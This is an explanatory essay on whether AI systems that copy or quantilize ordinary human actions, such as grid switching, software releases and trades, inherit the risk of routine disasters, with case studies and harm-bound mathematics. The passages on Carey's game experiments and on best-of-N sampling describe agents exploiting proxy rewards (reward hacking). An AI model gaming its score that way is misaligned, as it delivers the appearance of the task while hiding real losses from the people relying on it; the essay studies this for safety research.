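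In July 2026, the Australian communications regulator, ACMA, took Optus Mobile to court (ACMA, 2026). It alleges 1,005 breaches of two legal obligations. Each breach carries a maximum penalty of A$250,000, so the total could reach about A$251 million. Optus companies had already paid more than A$12 million in penalties over emergency calls during an outage in November 2023.

### A blackout with no single cause

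In all four of these accidents, investigators could point to something a person did or failed to do. The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal is different. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, it was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first to result from excessive voltage. Both countries lost power across their entire mainland. Restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation, an engineering news site.

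The closest thing to a triggering action was a standard response to an earlier problem. When power flows on the grid began to oscillate, French and Spanish operators calmed them with their agreed procedure, which also raised the voltage, though not beyond the permitted range. During the oscillations, voltage had at times been too low, so operators had disconnected some of the *shunt reactors*, devices that lower the voltage. Staff had to reconnect these manually. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

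Several other conditions made high voltage dangerous. Many renewable generators in Spain ran in a mode that did not respond to changes in voltage. Some conventional generators gave less voltage support than the rules required, and the rules set no penalty for this. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin below the level at which equipment disconnects to prevent damage.

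At 12:32:57, generators around Granada disconnected. They had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further, and more generators disconnected 19 and 20 seconds later. Within 24 seconds of the first loss, Spain's alternating-current links to France and Morocco had also disconnected. Automatic systems cut off customers to save the grid, but this defense is meant for a shortage of power. It could not stop the voltage from rising, because lightly loaded lines tend to push voltage up.

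"There is no single cause," ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, said when the report came out (Euronews, 2026). Blaming the operators who calmed the oscillations would be hard to justify, because the oscillations were themselves dangerous. Leaving that response out of an AI's training data could have made the AI worse at running the grid. Checking each action separately would not have helped much either, since the voltage was still within limits after the operators had acted.

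Some of the contributing behavior broke the rules, and stricter enforcement might have caught it. For example, many generators had protection settings that diverged from the requirements or did not suit the grid. But past records contained no European blackout of this kind, so a system that had learned from them to run the Spanish grid would have needed a model of how the generators, reactors and lines affected one another to recognize the danger.

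### How large blackouts get

Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and colleagues compared the sizes of blackouts on real grids with computer simulations. They found that the sizes follow a *power law*, according to Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*. In a power law, large events become rarer at a steady rate as size increases:

probability that a blackout is larger than x ≈ C × x^(−α)

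C is a constant, and α is the same tail index that statisticians have estimated for nuclear accidents. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α were 3, a blackout ten times larger would be a thousand times rarer, and the largest 1% of blackouts would do about 5% of the total damage. If α were 1.2, a blackout ten times larger would be only about 16 times rarer, and the largest 1% would do about 46% of the damage. If α were 1 or below, as in the nuclear estimates, the average blackout size in the model would not be finite.

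The estimate of α depends heavily on the method. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020), which measures size by customers affected, notes that a simple fit to all the data puts α between 0 and 1. Methods that focus on the largest blackouts clearly indicate a finite average, which requires α to be above 1. The second result is the better guide to extreme losses, because a power law may describe only large blackouts well.

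A finite average can still be very hard to estimate. Halving the typical error in an estimated average takes four times as many observations with ordinary data, but about 64 times as many if α is 1.2. A company could keep careful records for decades and still have a poor estimate of its average yearly loss.

Researchers also disagree about why the sizes follow this pattern. Carreras, Dobson and colleagues suggested *self-organized criticality*, in which a system drifts toward a state where disturbances of any size can occur. On a grid, growing demand uses up spare capacity until a blackout prompts upgrades, and the cycle repeats. If they are right, a grid close to its limits is a normal result of how people run it.

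More recent studies found instead that a cascade either stays very small or takes out a substantial part of the grid. In that case, we could learn little from small blackouts about how often to expect a large one. Kornbluth and colleagues tried to reconcile the two results by varying the assumptions in a model, including how much overload a line can tolerate and how overloaded lines fail. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* proposes that blackout sizes follow a power law because city sizes do. When failing lines split a grid into islands, the number of people who lose power depends mainly on the size of the largest city in the affected island.

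These explanations conflict, but in all of them the size of a blackout depends on the condition of the grid or on where people live. Under any of them, a large blackout can start without an unusually bad mistake.

### The same keystrokes on a different day

Suppose a grid is fragile on one day in a thousand. A routine switching job has a one-in-ten chance of causing a blackout on a fragile day and no chance on any other day. The average risk is then one in 10,000 per job, so a record of 1,000 jobs would probably include no blackouts. Workers who checked the state of the grid and waited out the fragile days would avoid this risk by postponing one job in a thousand. Workers who don't check are as likely to do the job on a fragile day as on any other, and so is an AI that copies them.

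These numbers are invented, but real records can be just as reassuring. If each of the Optus upgrades had had a 10% chance of failing, there would still have been about a 21% chance that the first 15 would all succeed.

Giving the AI better information might not be enough either, if it has to stay close to what people do. Imperial's software had calculated the danger to its transformers 44 minutes in advance, but the operator was not watching the screen that showed it. Suppose that operators in this situation reduce the load only one time in a hundred. A quantilizer that picks from the best tenth of human actions can then reduce it at most ten times in a hundred, however good its information is. A KL penalty sets no such limit, but it would still penalize the system for a divergence of about 4.6 nats if it reduced the load every time. Anchoring is meant to discourage strange behavior, but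 here it would also discourage a sensible response to a warning that people usually miss.

The Optus outage partly supports staying close to typical behavior. None of the six earlier upgrades of that kind had involved locking the gateway, so an AI that copied them closely would not have locked it. But other kinds of firewall do normally need to be isolated, and an AI trained on firewall upgrades in general could easily have locked the gateway as the engineer did. The protection therefore depends on how narrowly the AI's designers define a similar job.

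An AI might also avoid some human slips. Software that keeps its place in a list would not have skipped step 8 in Arizona, and that would have prevented the accident on 8 September. But the line had shut down several times before, and losing it for any reason would have overloaded the transformers. The grid was therefore one failure away from a blackout until somebody changed how power was flowing.

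## How have ordinary orders and software releases caused large financial losses?

In finance, as on a power grid, one routine action can do enormous damage within minutes. A firm that trades by mistake usually bears most of the loss itself. But when many firms sell at once, prices fall for everyone, even if none of them made a mistake.

### One server out of eight

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million on unintended trades it made in about 45 minutes. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the SEC, the US securities regulator. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

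Knight used a program called a router to split each customer's order into smaller orders and send them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a scheme for small investors that day, and Knight had written new router code to take part. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To switch on the new function, programmers reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. That was safe only if the old code was gone from every server.

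Staff began copying the new code to the eight servers on 27 July, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. Missing a server is often a minor fault because the server keeps working as before. This time, the reused setting would activate Power Peg on that server.

Power Peg also could no longer stop when a customer's order was complete. It had originally done so by counting the shares it traded, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg.

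When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received or sold. The 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost more than $2 million per customer order. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

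In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse, because incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Going back to the previous version is a standard and usually sensible response to a faulty release, and an AI trained on the habits of good engineers might well have done the same.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails before the market opened, all mentioning an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not show the limit.

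Knight released the code in stages, which is supposed to catch this sort of error. The staged release probably didn't help because the orders that would activate the code only began to arrive on 1 August, after the release was complete.

The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the accident. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC press release, 2013).

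### A number in the wrong box

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth more than $7,000, so the order came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the size of the order, but looked at a field that depended on an outside data feed. The feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. That looked right because the trader meant to sell $58 million of shares. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

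Citigroup's order system had *hard limits*, which block an action outright, and warnings, which the operator can dismiss. It showed both kinds of message in a single pop-up with 711 lines, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the regulator responsible for the soundness of large British financial firms, 65 of those lines were for hard limits. The trader dismissed all the warnings with one click, without scrolling down.

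The hard limits applied to individual stocks. They stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares, which removed more than half the value of the basket. A second pop-up then showed that orders worth about $196 billion remained, and the trader clicked "OK". The FCA traced what happened to all 349 orders:

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Approximate value |
|---|---:|---:|
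| Hard limits in the order system blocked them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended them after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the $189 billion that reached the trading algorithm, partly because the algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day. This gave the trader time to notice a strange figure in another system and cancel the orders about 14 minutes after placing them. Meanwhile, an index of European shares had fallen just over 4% from its previous close, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

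Nobody else at the bank stopped the trade. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts. A third team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, according to the PRA. That team raised the problem by email about 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order.

Citigroup introduced the most useful control, a hard limit on the total value of a basket, at its New York desk in 2013 but never extended it to London. The FCA found that such a limit would have prevented the accident. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far, but Citigroup had loosened the threshold from 5% to 15% at the start of the COVID pandemic, when markets were unusually volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

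The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million, after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA considered the failures more serious because it had repeatedly criticized the firm's trading controls since 2018.

An AI trained on the desk's records would have learned how traders respond to warnings as well as how they enter orders. The system issued a warning for any basket above $100 million, and the client business behind this trade was worth more than a billion dollars, so warnings were probably common and traders probably dismissed them routinely. If so, an AI that stayed close to typical behavior would have dismissed them too.

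Hard limits don't depend on anyone's habits, but they catch only errors above the threshold. After the accident, Citigroup limited each of the London desk's baskets to $4 billion. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares could still enter an order almost 70 times the intended size without reaching the limit.

### What smaller losses reveal

Both firms had already had smaller accidents. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC criticized Knight for fixing that problem without checking whether its other systems could also send bad orders, and its loss in 2012 was about 60 times larger. Citigroup's London firm lost $2.7 million in May 2018, when an exchange rejected a purchase and its matching sale and staff resubmitted only part of the purchase in time. The firm's 2022 loss was about 18 times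 larger.

Banks call these *operational losses*, meaning losses from failures of people, processes or systems, or from outside events. In 2004, Marco Moscadelli analyzed data on these losses that banks had given to the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards. In some lines of business, extreme losses were likely enough under his fitted model that the average loss was not finite.

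As with nuclear accidents, a tail this heavy makes the average of past losses a poor guide, and the average of a short record is usually too low. With a tail index of 0.8, for example, the average roughly doubles each time the number of recorded losses increases sixteenfold. A bank that used its own past losses to estimate the expected harm from an AI trader would therefore probably underestimate it.

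Johanna Nešlehová, Paul Embrechts and Valérie Chavez-Demoulin discussed the problems with such results in 2006. A few losses that don't belong with the rest can make the whole tail look heavier than it is. Mixing different kinds of losses can mislead in a similar way, and data pooled from many banks are especially likely to combine different kinds.

These are good reasons to doubt that the average is infinite. But as with blackouts, even a finite average can be very difficult to estimate. Hard limits and capital reserves are useful partly because they don't require a precise estimate.

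### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered in about half an hour. The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, wrote the official account. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes it at length.

Markets were already nervous about Greek debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The fund company used an algorithm with a simple rule:

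contracts to sell per minute = 9% × contracts traded in the previous minute

The rule did not depend on price or time. Such a rule normally keeps a large seller from overwhelming the market, because the algorithm sells slowly when trading is slow. But volume can also rise because a market is in trouble. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, began rapidly passing the same contracts among themselves. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. Kirilenko and colleagues found that volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day.

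By 2:45 pm the E-mini had fallen 5.1%, and less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. The exchange then automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The price began to recover after the pause, but some individual shares continued to fall. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

Researchers disagree about how much of this the sell program explains. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2023) estimates the effect of a sale of this size with a formula the authors had fitted to about 400,000 large orders in individual US stocks. The formula predicted a fall of 0.61%, about an eighth of the actual fall. The paper suggests that speed could account for the difference, because the program took about 20 minutes, while two earlier programs of similar size had taken five and six hours. That is plausible, but a related model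 discussed in the paper predicts that selling 15 times faster would have a temporary effect 15 times larger, which would be more than the actual fall.

Albert Menkveld, who had the seller's own trading records, reached a different conclusion in a 2013 working paper. *Who Really Did Cause The Flash Crash?* (2013), a blog post by the broker Themis Trading, quotes his finding that the seller's trades did not directly cause any of the steep falls before the pause, but that heavy selling by others and a sharp price drop tended to follow those trades about 300 milliseconds later. He suggested that the crash came from how traders reacted to one another rather than from any one of them.

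In *The flash crash*, Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) later offered what they call suggestive evidence for a more specific cause. Traders normally keep prices in line by buying in one market and selling in another where the price is higher. This trading broke down, leaving the E-mini seller dependent on buyers in a single market. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen writes that the seller made most of the sales after the breakdown and overpaid by an estimated $99 million to $230 million. On this view, the seller was largely a victim of the crash. Yueshen adds that the true cause is still not understood.

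The official figures also count against blaming the program alone. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts when the market paused, so it sold the other 40,000 mostly while the E-mini was recovering. If its size were the main explanation, the second half of the sale should have kept the price down. But the first half may still have set off the reactions that Menkveld found. The program is best seen as one important contributor in a fragile market. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton took a similar view at the time, writing in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit".

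Imitating typical behavior might have helped if an AI had copied the pace of the earlier programs, since a sale spread over five or six hours would have put much less pressure on the market. But an AI that copied the rule of selling 9% of recent volume would have sped up just as the real algorithm did. Either approach could pass for typical behavior, and the two might look much the same on a quiet day.

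The high-frequency traders were also following their usual practice. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders often take the last few contracts available at the current price, just before the price moves. In calm markets, this only speeds up price changes slightly. On 6 May it made the fall worse, although the researchers concluded it did not cause the crash.

### When many firms sell at once

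The accidents at Knight and Citigroup both moved prices. At least 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight was trading, and Knight made more than half the trades in them. Some other investors lost money and some gained. But Knight itself bore a loss of more than $460 million, and Citigroup's accident disturbed European markets for only a few minutes. A single firm can largely prevent this kind of accident with its own hard limits.

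They do much less when every firm's orders are reasonable. Kyle and Obizhaeva describe the crashes of 1929 and 1987 as cases in which many people sold for the same reason. In 1929, investors had borrowed money to buy shares, and falling prices forced many of them to sell. In 1987, many funds used *portfolio insurance*, which meant selling index futures as prices fell to limit further losses. This was cautious for a single fund, but together the funds sold about $13 billion in a few days, and prices fell 32%.

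One seller can occasionally have a comparable effect. In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale sold €50 billion of index futures that a rogue trader had accumulated, and European share prices fell about 9%. Few firms hold nearly that much, so losses across the whole market usually require many firms to act together.

Suppose that 100 firms each trade $1 billion of shares on a given day. If each firm independently decides whether to buy or sell, with equal odds, most of the orders cancel out, and the typical imbalance between buying and selling is about $10 billion. If all the firms follow the same rule and sell, the imbalance is $100 billion. A correlation of 0.1 between the firms' decisions is enough to raise the typical imbalance to about $33 billion. No firm is trading more than before, so a risk manager who looks at one firm sees no change.

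Selling can also feed on itself. Suppose that each 1% fall in prices leads to enough automatic selling to cause a further fall of r%. The total fall is then:

total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − r)

Suppose each fall in price triggers sales that cause a further fall r times as large. If r is 0.5, an initial fall of 1% grows to 2%. If r is 0.9, it grows to 10%, and if r reaches 1, the fall never stops in this simple model. A 2012 study by Tugkan Tuzun, which Kyle and Obizhaeva describe, found that some funds holding financial stocks came close to r = 1 in 2008 and 2009. These funds used borrowed money or bet on falling prices, and had to adjust their holdings whenever prices moved. Someone studying one fund's past trades could not calculate r, because it depends on how much money other funds have in similar strategies.

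In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and react in the same way under stress, which would amplify a shock. It was also concerned that a weakness in a widely used model could cause many firms to misjudge the same risk. The committee presented these as possible future problems, not as causes of past crashes.

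Staying close to human behavior would not necessarily prevent large losses. Suppose 60% of human traders would sell in some situation and 40% would buy. If 100 AI traders copied that mix, each choosing at random and trading $1 billion, their sales would exceed their purchases by about $20 billion on average, the same as for 100 people. If each AI instead took the most common human action, all 100 would sell and the imbalance would be $100 billion. Each AI would have done what a typical trader does, but the market would have lost the buyers who disagreed.

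## What do the mathematical guarantees promise when ordinary actions are dangerous?

An AI that chooses among ordinary human actions takes on some of their risk. A quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction q of what people do. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor proved that it does at most a fixed multiple of the harm that people do. Whether that is reassuring depends mostly on how much harm people do.

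### A fixed multiple of human harm

Suppose the staff of a power company have four methods for a switching job. They use the standard method 60% of the time, a quicker one 30%, a still quicker one 8%, and the quickest 2%. The proxy reward is speed. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks from the quickest tenth of what people do. That tenth consists of the two quickest methods, whose probabilities rise tenfold, from 2% to 20% and from 8% to 80%. If q is 0.05, the quickest method's probability rises twentyfold to 40%. The second-quickest method gets the remaining 60%, because part of its original 8% fills the rest of the quickest twentieth.

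No action's probability ever rises by more than a factor of 1/q. As long as harm is never negative, expected harm can't rise by more than the same factor:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ expected harm of the base policy ÷ q

When q is 0.1, as MIRI notes, the expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base policy, and when q is 0.01 it is at most 100 times. These limits hold even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful or why.

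Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee of this kind. Suppose a designer wants an agent that does at most 10 times as much harm as people, but the agent is 50 times as likely as people to take one particular action. If that action causes all the harm, the agent does 50 times as much harm as people. A designer who doesn't know which actions are harmful can't rule this out, so the agent must be at most 10 times as likely as people to take any action. A quantilizer scores highest under this cap. It makes the best action as likely as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. Carey adds that if an agent ever takes an action that people never take, there is no limit on its expected harm.

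The proof assumes complete ignorance about where the harm is. Someone who knows that the quickest switching method is dangerous can forbid it, and will do better than any quantilizer. In several of the laboratory and power-grid accidents, including the one at Pirbright, somebody knew about the danger. Quantilization makes no use of such knowledge, though it is a sensible fallback for dangers that nobody has thought of.

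Best-of-N sampling, a method used with language models, closely resembles a quantilizer. The model writes N answers, a scoring program ranks them, and the user sees only the highest-ranked one. *BOND* (2024), which trains a model to give such answers directly, shows that best-of-N sampling makes no answer more than N times as likely as it was in the original model. In this respect, N = 100 corresponds to a quantilizer with q = 0.01. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), whether the method finds a rare exploit depends on how likely the exploit was in the original model and on the number of draws.

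Suppose the scoring program gives top marks to answers with a certain flaw. If one answer in a million has the flaw, only about one in 10,000 batches of 100 answers will contain it. If one answer in 20 has it, more than 99% of batches will, so the user will nearly always get a flawed answer. A formula in the same paper gives an upper limit of about 3.6 nats on the KL divergence from the original model for batches of 100. The limit is the same in both cases, so a designer could not tell them apart from the limit alone.

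### Losses that the score leaves out

Carey's version of the guarantee separates what the proxy reward measures from what it misses:

real performance = proxy reward + hidden reward

The hidden reward is negative when an action does harm that the score doesn't count. Carey calls human demonstrations *k-adequate* if their average hidden loss is at most k. The reasoning is that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions, but should then show it in the demonstrations. If the hidden reward is never positive, a quantilizer's performance has a floor:

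average real performance ≥ average proxy reward − k ÷ q

A smaller q raises the proxy reward but also increases the deduction. Suppose that a typical human action in some job earns $100 according to the proxy, the best tenth of actions earn $150 on average, and the best hundredth earn $180. The guaranteed performance per action is then:

| Average hidden loss per human action (k) | Imitation (q = 1) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
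|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $1 | $99 | $140 | $80 |
| $10 | $90 | $50 | −$820 |
| $1,000 | −$900 | −$9,850 | −$99,820 |

When people's hidden losses are tiny, moderate quantilization has a higher guaranteed minimum than imitation, but this advantage is gone at $10 per action. The last row shows the hidden loss in a job with a one-in-a-million chance of a billion-dollar accident, where the guarantee is useless for any q. The quantilizer may do much better than these minimums. But a company relying on the guarantee would need to know which row described its situation, and those situations look almost identical on a typical day.

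The guarantee also weakens if ordinary actions have large hidden benefits. Suppose half of the actions in some job each gain $1 million that the proxy doesn't count, and the other half each lose $1 million. People break even on average, so k is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 could still pick only from the losing half, and lose $1 million per action, if the proxy doesn't rank the other half higher. Carey's full formula allows for this with a second deduction, which grows with the largest possible hidden benefit.

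This is the weakness behind Taylor's caveat about ordinary actions with very high or very low value. Such hidden benefits are common in dangerous work, because many precautions bring no visible reward. A second check of Knight Capital's servers would have been worth more than $460 million in August 2012, but it would have lowered a score based on speed. A quantilizer using that score would have favored the releases in which people skipped the check.

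### Three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple computer games, each with a proxy reward that an agent could exploit. In the first, a car between two hills has to reach a finish line, but the proxy rewards it for being further to the right. In the second, a simulated robot has to hop forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward. The third is a pinball game whose proxy is the ordinary score. The real measure subtracts a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it can bounce and earn points indefinitely.

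The human demonstrations were 901 attempts at the car game, 3,835 at the hopping game and 380 games of pinball. Carey trained quantilizers with several values of q on the best demonstrations, an imitator on all of them, and a standard reinforcement learning agent on the proxy alone.

The reinforcement learning agent exploited the proxy in all three games. It parked the car on the right-hand hill, leaned the robot forward until it fell over, and trapped the pinball. The quantilizers got better real scores than this agent in every game. In the hopping game, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than the plain imitator, but those with larger values of q did not. In the car game and pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

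The results don't match the theory very well. The quantilizers did best at hopping, but only pinball met the conditions for the guarantee, because it was the only task where the hidden reward could never be positive. Carey points out that the guarantee applies to an ideal quantilizer that knows the whole base policy. The quantilizers tested had only a sample of human play and learned an approximation of the best part of it. The best 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games, which is very little to learn from.

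The experiments are reasonable evidence that quantilization limits how much a system exploits a bad score. They provide almost no evidence about rare disasters, because a one-in-a-million accident would be very unlikely to appear in a few thousand games.

### One in a million and one in a trillion

Suppose that people doing a routine job cause a disaster once in a million times. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then cause one as often as once in 10,000 times. If it does the job n times, and p is the chance of disaster each time, the chance of at least one disaster is:

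1 − (1 − p)^n

This assumes that the risks are independent. The table compares this job with one in which the human rate is one in a trillion:

| Human rate of disaster per act | Quantilizer's limit per act (q = 0.01) | Chance for people over 10,000 acts | Quantilizer's limit over 10,000 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | About 1% | About 63% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |

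The quantilizer multiplies the risk per act by at most 100 in both rows. In the first row, this turns a risk that a careful manager might tolerate into a probable disaster. In the second row, the result is still small enough for most organizations to accept. A rate of one in a trillion is plausible for bizarre plans because a person would have to do many unusual things in a row to carry one out.

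A similar result holds for an agent that moves between situations, some of which display a falsely high reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent that first visits every situation, then picks at random among those whose displayed reward is above a threshold. Its losses are close to zero if only a small fraction of the situations are corrupt. If there are at least as many corrupt situations as situations above the threshold, the result doesn't limit the agent's losses, because every situation it chooses from could be corrupt.

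The 63% is a worst case, which a quantilizer reaches only if all the danger lies in the best-scoring 1% of human actions. If every action carries the same one-in-a-million risk, it doesn't matter which ones the quantilizer picks, and the chance of disaster over 10,000 actions stays at about 1%. If the danger lies in slow or clumsy work that scores badly, the quantilizer is safer than people.

The expired disinfectant at Lanzhou was probably no faster to use than fresh disinfectant, so a quantilizer that ranked actions by speed would not have been especially likely to choose it. Skipped checks, which also appear in the accident record, do save time and money, and a proxy reward is likely to measure both. I expect the true multiplier to be well above 1 in jobs where checks can be skipped, but there is no data to estimate it from.

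### Choices that combine

The bound applies to whatever the quantilizer ranks, so if it ranks single actions, harm that depends on a combination of them can grow much faster. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, in which an agent makes one choice after another.

Suppose a trader has a 10% chance of selling heavily each minute, independently of other minutes, and that only six heavy sales in a row would crash the price. The chance of this in any given six minutes is one in a million. If heavy selling has the highest proxy reward, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses afresh every minute will sell heavily every time. No choice is more than 10 times as likely as it was for the trader, but the chance of a crash in those six minutes rises from one in a million to 100%.

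The quantilizer could rank whole six-minute plans instead. The tenfold cap would then apply to the complete sequence, so the chance of a crash could be at most one in 100,000. But the agent would also be less useful, because all six choices would share one factor of ten. If it were split evenly, each choice could become about 1.5 times as likely. For a plan with 10,000 choices, the increase would be about 0.02% each, and the agent would be hard to tell from an imitator. In general, a designer can't have both a strong guarantee over a long stretch of work and a large improvement in each action.

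### Why k is hard to measure

Everything so far assumes that k, or the human accident rate, is known. But in the settings that matter most, people usually have to estimate it from a record with few or no disasters.

For the second case, statisticians use the *rule of three*. If an event has not happened in n attempts, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability p is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. The rule works because the chance of a clean record, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death or complication. Drug regulators rely on the same rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

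A clean record rules out little. Optus's 15 successful firewall upgrades are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 18% (calculated exactly, because 15 is too few for the rule). A training set of 100,000 accident-free actions is compatible with an accident rate as high as one in 33,000. If the worst accident would cost a billion dollars, k could then be as high as $30,000 per action, which would make the deduction $300,000 for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

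Quantilization also increases the amount of evidence a company needs. To show that people cause a disaster less than once in a million actions, it needs about three million human actions without a disaster. To guarantee the same rate for a quantilizer with q = 0.01, it has to show that the human rate is below one in 100 million, which takes about 300 million such actions.

Driving is one of the few activities in which people have counted both the accidents and the exposure. Americans drove nearly three trillion miles in 2013, and 32,719 people died, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to show that they were as safe as this, or safer:

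| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The vehicles' rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate below the human one, if it is really 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

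The first figure in the table, 275 million miles, comes from the rule of three. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. A fleet of 10,000 could drive 11 billion miles in a little over five years. But the number of miles needed increases steeply as the difference to be detected shrinks. Kalra and Paddock calculate that detecting a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. They conclude that test driving alone can't establish safety, and recommend adding simulations, focused tests and pilot studies.

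These calculations also assume that nothing important changes during the test. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a message from Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that the argument holds only for the same system used in the same way. Strictly speaking, a major software update or a move to a new city restarts the count. The human record that a quantilizer relies on has the same limitation. Once a power grid has lost its spare capacity, an engineer can learn little about k from the fifty quiet years when it had plenty.

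*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that a cautious upper limit, like the one from the rule of three, can lead to worse decisions, and that people should start from everything they already know about the risk. In a hypothetical case, staff have followed an old procedure 100,000 times and a safer new one 30 times, both without an accident. The upper limit on the risk of an accident is then one in 33,000 for the old procedure and one in 10 for the new. Anyone who chose by the upper limit would keep the old procedure, however good the reasons for the new one.

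This criticism is fair, and it explains how anyone can believe in a rate of one in a trillion when nobody has watched a trillion actions. The belief has to come from understanding what the disaster would require. People can often understand this for bizarre actions, but accidents from routine actions usually depend on a hidden condition, such as an old fault in a program, and people's prior knowledge of that condition may be poor or wrong.

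Counting accidents also doesn't show how large they can be. If losses have a tail index of 1 or less, k is infinite in the model, and the guarantee is empty for every q, including q = 1. The laboratory record in "How has routine laboratory work caused outbreaks?" is too small to estimate an index, and the better estimates in "How have routine maintenance and updates cut off power and communications?" are above 1. The estimates for banks in "How have ordinary orders and software releases caused large financial losses?" are more worrying. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports that Marco Moscadelli found an index below 1 in six of eight lines of banking business, though only two were clearly below 1 statistically. It also gives an index of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber incident losses. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* reports that models of deaths in major earthquakes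 and pandemics can also have infinite averages.

Real losses are finite, but assuming a maximum loss doesn't make k easy to estimate. With a tail index of 0.65, raising the maximum tenfold slightly more than doubles the average loss, and raising it from a billion dollars to a trillion multiplies the average by about 11. The value of k then depends heavily on a judgment about the worst possible accident, which we can't determine from past data.

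### An exact copy

A designer can avoid the multiplication by setting q to 1, which means plain imitation. The deduction is then k instead of k/q, and the expected harm equals the human level. Even without measuring k, the designer knows that the AI adds no expected harm.

Carey's results strengthen this reply. If hidden losses and hidden benefits can both be of any size, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. This assumption is arguably the most realistic one for work on a power grid or in a market, where an ordinary decision can prevent a disaster as well as cause one. So for dangerous routine work, the theory supports copying people over trying to improve on them by quantilization.

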